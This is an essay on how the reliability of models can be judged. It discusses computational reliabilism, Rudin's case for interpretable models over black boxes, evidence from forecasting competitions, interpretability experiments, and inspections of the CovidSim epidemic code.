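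The boundary between the two kinds of task is not sharp. Modellers can test a climate model on the past century, and many of its parts on events that happen every day. Experts must then judge how much those tests reveal about a warmer world. Thompson and Smith say that expert judgement must be the final arbiter until the outcome is known. Durán and Formanek write that expert knowledge matters more than validation in climate science, because data are scarce. Their theory therefore depends most on expert knowledge, its weakest ground, where a track record is hardest to obtain.

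Thompson and Smith would rather forecasters state where a model stops being useful. One of them advised humanitarian organisations that forecasts of heatwaves in Pakistan were reliable enough to act on several days ahead. For other hazards, the forecast may contain almost no information, and they then recommend ignoring the model, even if it is the best available. Their own real-time systems display a "purple light" when the model enters a previously unexplored state. This warns of unfamiliar conditions only if the model can represent them.

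### Knowing when a model will stop working

A record can show that a model has worked without showing why, which makes it hard to predict when the model will fail. One well-known image classifier, which Durán also describes, learned to distinguish huskies from wolves partly by using snow in the background. It could build up a good record on typical pictures, but a person would need to know about the snow to predict that it would mistake a husky in a snowy garden for a wolf.

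Scientists have met the same problem with more complicated data. Doboszewski and Elder describe a machine-learning model that used the properties of a single galaxy to estimate how much matter its simulated universe contained, to within about 10 per cent. It failed on galaxies from a different set of simulations. The researchers could not easily find out why, because they did not know what the model had learned.

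Scorzato (2024), in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, argues that no amount of data alone can establish a model's reliability. Infinitely many models fit any set of observations but disagree about the next one, so every estimate of reliability depends on assumptions that nobody can fully test. People therefore need to know what those assumptions are. Scorzato measures a model's complexity by the length of the shortest statement of all its assumptions. He estimates this length at 100 to 10,000 characters for a typical scientific model, including the background theories it uses, and knows of no comparably short statement for a deep neural network. He concludes that interpretability is a precondition for judging reliability.

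His own example makes this conclusion look too strong. Newton's laws passed every test for more than two centuries before physicists found conditions in which they fail. The laws are short and easy to state, yet their users could not foresee where they would fail. Interpretability helped physicists afterwards, because they could see which assumptions to replace. It may make an early warning more likely, as it does with the snow, but it does not guarantee one.

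It can also be hard in practice to decide which record to consult. Suppose a program is right for 99 per cent of patients under 80 and 70 per cent of older ones, who make up 5 per cent of all patients. Its overall record is nearly 98 per cent, which would badly mislead an 82-year-old. The record for people over 80 is more relevant to her, and the record for those who also have her illness would be better still, but each narrower group contains fewer cases. Philosophers call the problem of choosing a group the generality problem. To decide which differences between patients matter, doctors need some idea of how the disease or the program works.

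### How much inspection remains

Durán and Formanek require the grounds of reliability to be reliable themselves. If a simulation depends on random numbers, for example, its users need a reason to think the program generating them works properly. That reason may depend on another method, which needs its own support. They admit they cannot say where this chain ends.

In practice, the chain involves a good deal of inspection, since programmers verify code partly by reading it and modellers test robustness by changing a model's structure. Under computational reliabilism, people don't need to follow every step of a computation, but they still need to examine the model. Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, similarly objects that nobody can judge an artefact's reliability without considering its internal features. He also questions how reliability passes from methods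 and experts to the program's results, and whether the theory can deal with opacity about errors.

Durán has since broadened the theory to cover machine learning. He defines reliability as a propensity to give true results, which is "not merely a matter of track record". Evidence of reliability includes technical performance, links with established science, and scrutiny by other researchers. His main example is a neural network that two computer scientists trained in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals in about 1,850 identity photographs. It scored 0.954 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups, where guessing scores 0.5. Durán still considers it unreliable, because crime depends on laws and social conditions that the network's developers ignored.

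This answer deals with an embarrassing case for the theory, but it also moves the theory away from the simple idea that success earns trust. Critics reject the network because of what they know about crime and about the evidence the network used. Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine that gave patients overdoses, is a better example for Durán. Its developers had tested the software too little, its error messages were cryptic, and it had no backup to prevent a software fault from causing harm. People could have discovered all of this before the first accident without tracing any calculations.

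### Rare errors that matter

Humphreys, who had looked to reliabilism as a replacement for transparency, later raised a different objection. A program can be very accurate on average and still make an occasional error so serious that people should stop trusting it. If police run 100,000 searches with a face-recognition program that fails once in every 1,000, about 100 of the results will be wrong, and each could implicate an innocent person. The danger is greater when the program's answer decides the case than when DNA or other evidence can correct the mistake.

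Durán accepts that this is a real challenge. He argues that such errors occur when one of the supports for reliability is inadequate, incorrect or missing. With Ariane 5, for instance, engineers had not verified the reused software for the new rocket. He also proposes conditions under which people should suspend, revise or override their trust in a program. This defence is useful if engineers can identify the gap before launch. After an accident, though, someone can usually name a check that would have caught the fault, so the defence may explain failures only in hindsight.

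*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity* takes the theory beyond programs working alone.

The 2026 paper treats complementarity, where a person and an AI system do better together than either would alone, as one more sign that their joint results are reliable. Such signs give people reasons to act on a result, but later evidence can overturn those reasons.

### Trust with conditions

Doboszewski and Elder defend a more cautious version of the view. They would trust an opaque method if its training data cover a wide range of possibilities, and if its users keep track of possible biases and have tested it in a domain that scientists already know from other methods. In a new domain, they also want its results to agree with those of independent methods.

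A search for asteroids in images from the Hubble Space Telescope meets these conditions fairly well. More than 11,000 volunteers found 1,488 asteroid trails, and researchers used the volunteers' classifications to train a program that then searched the full archive. It reported 2,487 new trails, of which scientists confirmed 1,701. An expert could check each reported trail by looking at the picture, so nobody needed to know why the program had picked it out. But these checks could not show how many trails the program had missed.

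Independent checks are harder to find at the edge of what instruments can observe. PRIMO, an image-processing method, produced a picture of the black hole in the galaxy M87 that was about twice as sharp as earlier versions. It fills gaps in the telescope data with patterns learned from simulations. Doboszewski and Elder would not rely on details finer than the telescopes can resolve, because no independent method can yet confirm them. PRIMO's developers also published a version blurred to the telescopes' resolution, which researchers can compare with images made by other methods.

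## What a simpler model costs in accuracy and gains in checking

People would depend less on such indirect checks if they could understand the model itself. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that for decisions about bail, loans or medical treatment, a model simple enough to understand is often as accurate as one that nobody can follow. The case for using simpler models depends on how much accuracy people give up and whether they catch more mistakes.

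Rudin calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to understand or if its owner keeps it secret. An interpretable model has a restricted form, such as a short list of rules, so that a person can see how it reaches each output.

### Three rules against 130 factors

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, the proprietary program that scores defendants in US courts. By her count, it needs more than 130 factors. An algorithm called CORELS searched data from Broward County, Florida, and produced this model instead:

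- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Rudin reports that the two models have similar rates of false alarms and missed arrests on the Broward County data, though she does not give the figures. The comparison is weak evidence about neural networks, because COMPAS is not a machine-learning model; experts designed it from surveys. The comparison does suggest that more than a hundred extra factors can add almost nothing to accuracy. Rudin supports the broader claim with studies in which interpretable methods predicted reoffending about as well as standard machine learning.

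CORELS looks for the list of rules that minimises

share of past cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

The analyst chooses λ, the penalty added to the error rate for each rule, and prefers the list with the lowest total. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be worth including. Suppose three rules get 34 per cent of cases wrong and ten rules get 31 per cent wrong. The totals are 0.37 and 0.41, so the analyst chooses the shorter list. With λ at 0.001, the totals are 0.343 and 0.32, and the analyst chooses the longer list.

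A short list also leaves less room for clerical mistakes. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of entries, the chance of at least one mistake among 130 is

1 − 0.99^130 ≈ 73 per cent

If each entry has a 1 per cent chance of being mistyped, a model that uses only age, sex and prior offences has about a 3 per cent chance of receiving at least one wrong entry. A judge who reads the model's rules can also see that they ignore how serious the current crime is. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know COMPAS ignores it too.

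Many researchers would keep the black box and build a second, simpler model to explain it. Rudin objects that if the explanation matched the original everywhere, people could use the explanation and discard the original. If it matches for 90 per cent of people, it misdescribes the decision for the rest. Even an explanation that closely matches the original's decisions can give the wrong reasons for them. Journalists at ProPublica built a simple model to explain COMPAS scores. Their model depended on race, and they concluded that COMPAS did too. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so their model could have used race to approximate scores that COMPAS calculated from age and criminal history alone.

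### Many equally good models

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman described two cultures in his field. Members of the larger one assumed that a fairly simple process had produced their data and tried to estimate its parameters. The others treated the process as unknown and judged an algorithm by how well it predicted new cases. Breiman sided with the smaller group and thought accurate prediction generally needed methods too complex to interpret. A decision tree, for example, is a branching series of questions about a case, and a person can follow it. Breiman's random forests combine the votes of hundreds of these trees, and a person can't follow their combined effect.

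Breiman also noticed that very different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. For example, an analyst who wants to predict an outcome from five of 30 available variables has 142,506 sets to choose from, and many may give almost the same error. Breiman took this as a reason to combine models, whereas Rudin argues for searching among them for one that people can understand.

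*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) develops her argument formally. The Rashomon set contains every model that performs nearly as well as the best one, and the Rashomon ratio is

models in the Rashomon set / all models under consideration

When the Rashomon set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model. In the paper's experiments, different standard methods tended to give similar results on data with large Rashomon sets, and accurate simple models existed for that data. An analyst can therefore run several standard methods first. If they score about the same, a simple model is worth looking for.

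Noise helps to explain why this happens so often with data about people. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows that noisier data lead to larger Rashomon ratios because of how analysts usually train models. When an outcome is uncertain, extra detail may not improve yes-or-no predictions. Suppose 60 per cent of people with more than three prior offences are arrested again. A simple model gives them all a 60 per cent chance, while a detailed model splits them into two equal groups with chances of 55 and 65 per cent. Both models predict an arrest for everyone, so both are right 60 per cent of the time, although the detailed model gives better probabilities.

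The argument does not guarantee that a simple model exists. An enormous number of neural networks might recognise faces equally well, but a person might not be able to follow any of them. Rudin presents the idea as a theory and accepts that simple models may be hard to find, so researchers have to measure any loss of accuracy from using a simpler model on each task.

### Tables, photographs and text

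In a table with meaningful columns, people have already extracted much of the useful information. A column for prior offences, for example, reduces years of records to one directly relevant number. A colour photograph of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels contains three million numbers, and none of them means much alone. If a dog moves ten pixels to the left, most of the numbers change, but the picture still shows a dog. No short rule about particular pixels can reliably identify it, so the model has to build its own features, such as edges and ears, through many layers of calculation. Text is similarly difficult because a word like "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, depending on its position.

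Rudin accepts that deep networks have a large advantage with images. To make them easier to follow, she and her colleagues designed a network that compares parts of a photograph with parts of its training pictures. It might label a bird a clay-coloured sparrow because the head and throat resemble those of sparrows in those pictures. Networks of this kind are roughly as accurate as the ones they were built from. A user can see which comparisons decided the answer, but a deep network still determines what counts as similar.

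Simple models do much better on data in tables. In a 2018 contest run by the credit-scoring company FICO, the organisers told entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin's team entered an interpretable model instead and won a prize, and she reports no difference in performance between the two kinds of model. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites David Hand's finding that simple models often achieve more than 90 per cent of the predictive power of complex ones on a standard collection of datasets. The remaining gap can still matter. For example, always guessing the most common answer might be wrong half the time, and the best complex model 10 per cent of the time. A simple model that achieves 90 per cent of that improvement would be wrong 14 per cent of the time, making 40 more mistakes than the complex model in every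 1,000 cases.

More recent comparisons also find small differences. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) takes a large network for tables and changes its last step so that users can see how much weight each known case has in a prediction. On 55 tables, three versions of the changed network averaged between 82.79 and 82.88 per cent accuracy, against 82.91 for a similar model without the readable step. The original network reached 83.33 per cent at its best, which would mean about 450 fewer mistakes in 100,000 decisions than the best readable version. The loss in accuracy is small partly because the change is modest. People still can't follow how the network decides which cases are alike.

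*XNNTab* (2025) describes a neural network for tabular data that its developers consider interpretable. The network beat simpler interpretable models on nearly every dataset. It matched XGBoost, a popular black-box method that adds up many decision trees, on two datasets and did slightly worse on three. Developers have an interest in showing that their own models do well. Rudin complains that journals reward large gains, so researchers put less effort into tuning the methods they hope to beat, and inventors of interpretable models face the same temptation.

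Accuracy also depends on which interpretable method is used. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 such methods on 216 tables of data. Two methods consistently led at predicting a quantity, but no ranking held from one table to the next when the task was to sort cases into two classes. An analyst who tries one simple method and gives up may therefore overestimate how much accuracy a simpler model loses. Finding a good simple model can also take longer, because methods that explicitly search for the sparsest models were much slower to train.

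Tests on a fixed dataset can also miss improvements in accuracy that come from interpreting a model's results. Rudin worked on a project to predict electrical failures in New York City from records that went back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent. But because the team could interpret the results, they found errors in the data and false assumptions about how the records were produced. Correcting these improved the predictions significantly, and the team's most accurate models were simple.

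Rudin proposes requiring organisations that introduce a black box for high-stakes decisions to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. This would replace a general argument about the trade-off with a measurement. She also suggests a stricter rule prohibiting the use of a black box when an equally accurate interpretable model exists.

### What forecasting competitions found

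Green and Armstrong (2015), in *Simple versus complex forecasting*, found 32 papers with 97 comparisons between simple and complex methods. The simple method was more accurate, or about as accurate, in 81 of the comparisons. In the 25 papers that gave figures, the complex methods' errors were 27 per cent larger on average.

These results depend on an unusual definition of simplicity. Green and Armstrong call a method simple if the people who use the forecast can understand it, however many variables it has. One of their simple models predicts US presidential elections from 27 equally weighted variables. Its error was 29 per cent lower than that of the best of nine established regression models, each of which used only some of those variables.

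*Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?*, a 2025 article by Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues on whether scientists should prefer simple models, distinguishes two kinds of simplicity. A model can have few components, or it can have little freedom to fit the data. The election model has many components but almost no such freedom, because nobody fits its weights. It therefore supports caution about estimating parameters, which Saltelli also urges, but not caution about adding detail, since including more detail made it more accurate.

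Green and Armstrong asked repeatedly for evidence against their conclusion, but they rated the methods' complexity themselves and do not claim their review is comprehensive. The review also predates the competitions in which complex methods did best.

The M competitions, named after the forecaster Spyros Makridakis, give everyone the same past data and compare their forecasts with what happened next. Simple methods did well in the first three. One of them, exponential smoothing, updates an estimate of the current level:

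new level = α × latest value + (1 − α) × old level

If α is 0.3, the old level is 100 and today's sales are 120, the new level is 106, which becomes tomorrow's forecast. Green and Armstrong calculated that the two simplest suitable methods in the first competition had errors 34 per cent smaller than those of the complex methods. By the third competition, the advantage had shrunk to less than 1 per cent, perhaps because fewer people entered complex methods that had already failed.

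The fourth competition, M4, used 100,000 time series. According to the University of Nicosia's *The M Competitions and their far reaching contributions*, 12 of the 17 most accurate methods combined several approaches, mostly statistical ones. Slawek Smyl of Uber won with a hybrid of statistics and machine learning that was close to 10 per cent more accurate than the organisers' benchmark, itself a combination of forecasts. But complexity alone did not help. Pure machine-learning methods did worse than standard statistical ones, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *Decision Makers Should Rely on Hybrid Forecasting Models*.

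Machine learning clearly won the *M5 accuracy competition*, in which entrants forecast 42,840 series of sales at Walmart, the American retailer. *Blending gradient boosted trees and neural networks* (2023) reports that those two techniques outperformed statistical methods, reversing earlier findings. Yet only 7.5 per cent of the teams beat the best simple benchmark, a version of exponential smoothing, and even the winner beat it on only 58.5 per cent of the series.

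The amount of related data probably explains much of the change. In *Kaggle's Forecasting Competitions*, Bojer and Meldgaard reviewed six contests on a data science website and found that combinations of models trained across many series tended to beat methods that treated each series separately. One product's sales record may be too short and noisy to reveal how demand rises before a holiday, but a model trained on thousands of products can learn the pattern once and apply it to all of them. A simple model therefore loses more accuracy where such data are plentiful, even when the data are tabular. These contests cannot show how much accuracy would be lost by simplifying the models that Puy and colleagues studied in 2022, which had no validation data.

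### The case against preferring simple models

Andrew Gelman, who with Shalizi described the cycle of checking and expanding models, knows of no good general justification for preferring fewer parameters. He often uses simple models because they take less effort to fit and understand, but he does not think this makes them better. He endorses the statistician Radford Neal's argument that when a simple model beats a complex one, as sometimes happens, modelers should find out why and build a different complex model that captures the reason.

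Hospital death rates show how this can work. Suppose 5 per cent of patients die nationally, but at one small hospital three out of 20 died, or 15 per cent. A model with a separate rate for every hospital would predict 15 per cent there next year, which is probably far too high. A model with a single national rate would do better for small hospitals but would miss large ones that really are dangerous. A third model can keep a rate for every hospital but pull it towards the national one:

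estimate = w × hospital's own rate + (1 − w) × national rate

w = n / (n + 180)

Here n is the number of patients, and 180 stands for a value that analysts would estimate from how much hospitals differ. The small hospital gets a weight of 0.1 and an estimate of 6 per cent. A hospital with 243 deaths among 1,620 patients has the same raw rate, but its weight is 0.9 and its estimate is 14 per cent. The model has a separate rate for each hospital, yet small samples hardly move these rates. Gelman would like models in general to work this way, with a great many parameters that barely matter until there are enough data. He admits that analysts can easily lose control of a large model when they fit it to a small dataset, so in practice he starts with a simple model and expands it.

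Very large neural networks pose a harder problem for O'Neill's conjecture that error falls and then rises as a model grows. Suppose 20 noisy data points come from a cubic curve. A cubic, with four coefficients, fits them well. A polynomial with 20 coefficients can pass through every point, but usually swings wildly between them. The conjecture implies that adding more coefficients would increase the error further. Dubova and colleagues describe research in which the error instead falls again once a model has many more parameters than data points, a pattern called double descent. In their illustration, polynomials of degree 3 and degree 1,000 both predict well.

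The explanation may lie in how computers fit such models. Take a model with two weights and a single observation:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 and y = 2

If x₁ and x₂ are both 1 and the target is 2, weights of 1 and 1 fit perfectly, and so do weights of 101 and −99. If x₂ drops to 0.9, the first pair predicts 1.9 and the second predicts 11.9. A common fitting method starts both weights at zero, adjusts them in small steps and arrives at 1 and 1. The method has no explicit rule favouring small weights, but its procedure has that effect, which researchers call implicit regularisation. In a very large model, a similar tendency can favour smooth curves over ones that swing sharply.

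Double descent shows that adding parameters does not always make predictions worse. This is little help to someone who simulates a nuclear waste store and has no outcomes to fit the parameters to. Dubova and colleagues also say that nobody yet knows how well such large models perform in entirely new settings. And someone who reads the larger polynomial's 1,001 coefficients learns very little about the curve.

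Dubova and colleagues do not think simplicity guarantees understanding. A curve with a single parameter can produce patterns of any complexity, including the outline of an elephant. A model of memory with thousands of artificial neurons can make sense to a scientist who thinks about brain areas instead of individual cells. Experts also misread models that look simple. Green and Armstrong cite a study in which 90 economists answered questions about standard regression results and got about two-thirds of the answers substantively wrong.

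### Pricing apartments with a visible model

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether people catch more errors when they can see how a model works. Across four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, including its size and number of bathrooms.

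The researchers randomly assigned each participant to see one of four versions of the model. It used either two of the facts or all eight, and participants either saw the coefficients, the amounts by which each fact changed the price, or saw the model as a black box. All four versions made the same predictions for nearly every apartment, so differences in people's answers had to come from the presentation.

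The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms much too high. The researchers invented such an apartment to see how far people would move away from the model's price.

| Experiment | Participants | What was different | Effect of visible coefficients on the unusual apartment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Original New York prices | People stayed closer to the model's mistake |
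| 2 | 750 | Prices a tenth as high | People stayed closer to the model's mistake |
| 3 | 1,000 | People made their own estimates before seeing the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Some people saw a warning that the apartment was unusual | Closer to the mistake without the warning, no significant difference with it |

In the first two experiments, people who saw the two-fact model with its coefficients were best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its advice on ordinary apartments no more closely than people who saw the eight-fact black box. They could have done better by following it more closely, because the model was more accurate than its users on those apartments. People who saw the eight-fact model with its coefficients did worst, both at guessing the model's output and at estimating the real price, although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

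Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons why seeing the coefficients made the mistake harder to correct. People may have been too busy with the numbers to notice the odd combination of rooms. They may also have fixed on a high price after correctly working out what the model would predict, since in the first two experiments they had to guess its prediction before giving their own. The fourth experiment left out that guess, and visible coefficients still made people worse at correcting the mistake unless they saw the warning, which favours the first explanation. The third experiment can't separate the two, because people who had priced the apartment themselves had both looked at it more carefully and started from a different number.

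*Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) reports another experiment, in which people used explanations to pick the more accurate of two black-box models. The number of features had no detectable effect on their choices (estimated effect 0.02, 95 per cent interval −0.03 to 0.06). This extends the doubt about small models to a different task, but the experiment tested explanations of black boxes, which Rudin rejects, rather than models that people could read directly.

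### Users and auditors

Random assignment makes the apartment experiments good evidence about ordinary users who judge one case at a time, but they are much weaker evidence about auditors. Nobody asked the participants to look for faults in the model, and each person saw only about a dozen apartments after a short training phase. The researchers also used just one kind of model in one housing market, and say that results might differ with experts or other tasks. Later experiments with people who audit language models more closely resemble professional inspection.

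The researchers read the model's coefficients, as an auditor would, saw that it would overvalue extra bathrooms, and designed an apartment whose price it would get badly wrong. They say this would have been harder with a black box. An auditor who could run a black box might still have found the fault by entering the same apartment with one, two and three bathrooms and seeing the predicted price rise by $350,000 with each added bathroom. The participants could not do this because they could not choose the inputs. Finding the fault this way would take much longer if bathrooms affected the price only in combination with several other features.

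People have also found faults of this kind in neural networks. Rudin describes researchers who found that their chest X-ray network was picking up the word "portable" on the image, which indicated the type of machine and not the patient's condition. She argues that an interpretable model would have made the problem impossible to miss. That may be true for someone who examines the model before a hospital adopts it, but the apartment experiments give less reason to expect that a busy doctor would notice the problem when shown the model's workings beside each patient's result.

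Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding a model's workings until the user asks for them, warning users about unusual cases, and having users make their own estimate first. None of this would stop an auditor from reading the coefficients beforehand. Researchers could test Rudin's three rules in the same way, by giving judges cases in which the current crime is exceptionally serious and seeing whether those who can read the rules allow for that seriousness, which the rules leave out.

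## What was found when large simulations were inspected

A simulation that guides government policy may have thousands or millions of lines of code. Inspecting it is a research project in itself, whereas an auditor can read a handful of coefficients in a minute. Researchers have inspected the Imperial College epidemic model, CovidSim, and several global climate models.

### A forecast of 510,000 deaths

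CovidSim simulates individuals who may infect one another at home, school, university or work. Imperial's epidemiologists adapted it from a model for pandemic influenza. According to Puy and Saltelli, it had about 15,000 lines of code, written over some 13 years. Neil Ferguson, who led the team, said the code was "all in my head, completely undocumented". *Enhancing Covid-19 Decision-Making by Creating an Assurance Case for Simulation Models* (2020) quotes this remark and calls it defensible, because the team had so little time. But the paper also asks for reasons to believe that a model designed for influenza, with its original parameters, suited a new disease.

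*Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020), published by Imperial College London on 16 March, forecast about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain if nobody tried to slow the epidemic. The forecast assumed that each case would infect 2.4 people on average while nobody was immune, a number known as R0. The range quoted in Saltelli's manifesto came from varying R0 alone. The report's results table gives 410,000 deaths at the lowest R0 considered and 550,000 at the highest. A modelling note released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) estimates 570,000 deaths for England alone, with a range of 150,000 to 1.2 million.

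The three-compartment model gives a quick check on the headline figure. With an R0 of 2.4, it predicts that about 88 per cent of the population will catch the disease. The figure in CovidSim was 81 per cent, according to *Impact assessment of non pharmaceutical interventions NPIs to reduce COVID 19 mortality* (2020), a summary from Oxford's Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine. At the same risk of death per infection, the small model would predict about 550,000 deaths. Saltelli could fairly argue that three numbers were enough to warn ministers of a disaster.

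The three-compartment model was not enough for choosing a response. Report 9's main message was that Britain would have to combine several measures, and the model does not represent schools, so it cannot estimate the effect of closing them. One package in Report 9 closed schools and universities, isolated cases, quarantined their households and reduced other contacts. With an R0 of 2.4, Imperial's table gives 8,700 deaths if the closures begin at 60 new intensive-care cases a week, and 39,000 if they begin at 400.

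### Rerunning the code

Imperial published the report without the code, which programmers cleaned up before releasing. John Carmack, a video-game developer who helped, wrote that it had been a single file of 15,000 lines, according to posts reproduced in the forum thread *COVID-19 CovidSim Model*. Nature's *Critiqued coronavirus simulation gets thumbs up from code-checking efforts* (Chawla, 2020) reported that software engineers had called the code "horrible" and "a buggy mess", and that one critic considered such shortcomings normal in code by scientists who are not software specialists.

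Stephen Eglen, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge, reran the model for CODECHECK, a project he co-founded to test whether others can repeat published computations. CODECHECK (2020) published his certificate on 29 May. The University of Cambridge reported that his output was identical to the files Ferguson had produced with the same code, and mostly within 5 per cent of the numbers in Report 9. Imperial College London's *Codecheck confirms reproducibility of COVID-19 model results* gives three reasons for the small differences from Report 9. The new code produces the same result every time for a given set of random numbers, the population data had changed slightly, and Eglen averaged ten runs where Report 9 had used one.

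Eglen did not review the epidemiology, and he ran the cleaned-up code, not the original program behind Report 9. Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues also tried the original program in *The Impact of Uncertainty on Predictions of the CovidSim Epidemiological Code* (2021). They reproduced Report 9 exactly on the Azure cloud service but could not get the same results on a Linux machine.

The certificate came 74 days after the report, when Britain had been in lockdown for more than two months. Eglen needed a high-performance computer and help from a second specialist, according to DAMTP, his department at Cambridge. But much of the delay probably came from waiting for the code. Eglen checked an epidemic model from the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine only eight days after the date on its preprint, even though that analysis took several days to run (Eglen, 2020, *CODECHECK certificate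 2020-008*).

Rerunning a model's code repeats any mistakes in it. *Reproduction as a Means of Evaluating Policy Models* (2021) proposes the stronger test of building a second model of a different type, based as far as possible only on published information about the original. The example is again the London School's model, which divides the population into compartments, whereas the new model simulates individuals. The paper reports that both models lead to the same policy advice, which makes the advice less likely to be the result of a bug or a quirk of method.

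Even a model that anyone can rerun may not support its conclusions. In *CODECHECK certificate 2020-011*, Eglen (2020) easily reproduced another Imperial model, which estimated how well lockdowns and other measures had worked in Europe. According to Lund University's *Model used to evaluate lockdowns was flawed*, Swedish researchers then argued in *Nature* that this model had fundamental shortcomings and could not support the published conclusions. They disputed the model's assumptions, which Eglen had not set out to check.

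### Was the code badly written?

Zapletal, Höhler and colleagues used a tool called SoftWipe to rate how well 48 scientific programs follow coding standards (*The SoftWipe tool and benchmark for assessing coding standards adherence*, 2021). CovidSim scored 2.7, the second-worst result, while the best program scored 9.0. SoftWipe checks for problems such as duplicated code, overcomplicated functions and compiler warnings. A compiler translates code into machine instructions, and it might warn that a line stores 2.9 in a variable meant for whole numbers, which would make the program continue with 2 instead.

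Zapletal and colleagues say a low score means that errors are more likely, not that a program is wrong. They cite earlier research that links such warnings to faults, but their own evidence is thin. Across three non-scientific programs, reported bugs fell from 7.7 to 4.0 to 0.8 per thousand lines as the score rose from 3.7 to 5.2 to 7.4. SoftWipe also helped them catch an error in one of their own programs, which had been overestimating how fast new species form. They think they would otherwise have missed it, because the program had not crashed or given implausible results.

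Carmack also ran code analysis tools on CovidSim and thought it did better than a lot of more modern code. In Imperial's press release, he says that bugs were found and fixed, "but generally in paths that weren't enabled or hit". Bugs in code that a simulation never runs cannot affect its results, but they could make the results of a later study wrong if it switched those parts on, for example to simulate vaccination.

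CovidSim partly supports Newman's argument that opacity comes from poor engineering. Carmack spent a few weeks as what he called "a code janitor", and Imperial said that restructuring the code, which the team did during the pandemic to reduce technical debt, had made changes quicker and more reliable. But Eglen reproduced the report's findings despite the untidy code, and a low SoftWipe score alone is no reason to reject them.

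### Nineteen parameters out of 940

Edeling and colleagues studied how uncertainty in CovidSim's inputs affected its forecasts. They counted 940 parameters, many of which, including those for vaccination, were not used in the Covid-19 simulations. With advice from the Imperial team, they chose 60 to vary in trial rounds and kept 19 for the final analysis.

Even 19 parameters are too many for a complete grid. Trying three values of each would take 3^19 runs, or about 1.2 billion. Edeling and colleagues instead started with one value of each parameter and fitted a smooth approximation to CovidSim's output, adding new values where the approximation did worst:

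error = CovidSim's output − output predicted by the approximation

If the approximation predicts 9,000 deaths for a new value of one parameter and CovidSim gives 12,000, the analysts add more runs for that parameter. They don't need to add runs for a parameter where CovidSim gives 9,050, close to the prediction. Adding runs only where they were needed reduced the work to 3,000 runs for each of two scenarios, which still required a supercomputer.

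Both scenarios used the package of measures described above. In the early-closure scenario, R0 was 2.4 and schools closed at 60 new intensive-care cases a week. In the late-closure scenario, R0 was 2.6 and schools closed at 400 cases a week. Three parameters accounted for roughly half the variance in deaths with early closure and two-thirds with late closure. They were the delay before isolating cases, the effect of social distancing on contacts, and the latent period (the time between catching the disease and becoming infectious). The latent period mattered most for a brief time at the start of the epidemic.

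These results partly support Puy and Saltelli, who think large models carry many parameters that hardly matter. Puy and Saltelli also worry about interactions between parameters, but here interactions accounted for no more than 10 to 20 per cent of the variance. The analysis cannot show that the other 921 parameters hardly matter, because Edeling and colleagues never varied 880 of them. They say their method could not have handled all the inputs at once.

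To measure how much CovidSim magnified uncertainty, they divided the average coefficient of variation of its output by that of its inputs:

early closure: 0.610 / 0.195 = 3.13

late closure: 0.387 / 0.195 = 1.99

The paper's abstract describes this as magnification "by up to 300%", meaning a factor of about three. This is less alarming than it sounds, because a model that simply multiplied eight independent inputs with the same spread would magnify their uncertainty by about as much.

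The range of forecast deaths matters more for policy. For the early-closure scenario, Report 9 forecast 8,700 deaths, and the updated code gives 9,500 with the same settings. When Edeling and colleagues allowed for uncertain inputs, the average forecast was almost double that, with a small chance of five or six times as many deaths as in Report 9. The original figure was near the lower end of the likely range, which a minister who saw only that figure would not have known.

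Neither scenario matched the actual number of deaths. The early-closure scenario clearly predicted too few, even allowing for uncertainty in its inputs. The late-closure scenario came closer but still did not fit the data well. In both, the simulated epidemic started too late, and a small timing error has a large effect at that stage. If infections double every four days, a simulation that starts eight days late will have only a quarter of the real number.

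The mismatch therefore does not prove that CovidSim's rules were wrong, and Ferguson's team had not claimed that its settings would match deaths in the following months. But it leaves an inspector unsure whether the cause was the start date, R0, the closure thresholds or the rules, which is the kind of problem Lenhard and Winsberg describe. Edeling and colleagues took the rules as given, so they could not separate these explanations. Neither they nor Eglen nor Zapletal and colleagues examined how a lockdown affects people who cannot work from home, which was one of Saltelli's main concerns.

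Later researchers have varied the rules of epidemic simulations as well as the numbers. *Simulate, Reason, Decide* (2026), a paper on using language models to reason about simulations, reports a test of three assumptions in a Covid-19 scenario. Replacing permanent immunity with immunity that fades after 180 days raised the peak infection rate by 22.3 per cent and added 15,240 deaths. Assuming mostly severe cases instead of mostly mild ones raised the peak by only 8.1 per cent but added 31,100 deaths. Of the three, severity had the smallest effect on the peak and the largest on deaths, so an inspector has to check the output that matters for the decision. *Sensitivity Analysis and Optimization of Stochastic Epidemic Models under Parameter Uncertainty* (2026) notes that there is still comparatively little sensitivity analysis of epidemic models that include chance, as CovidSim does.

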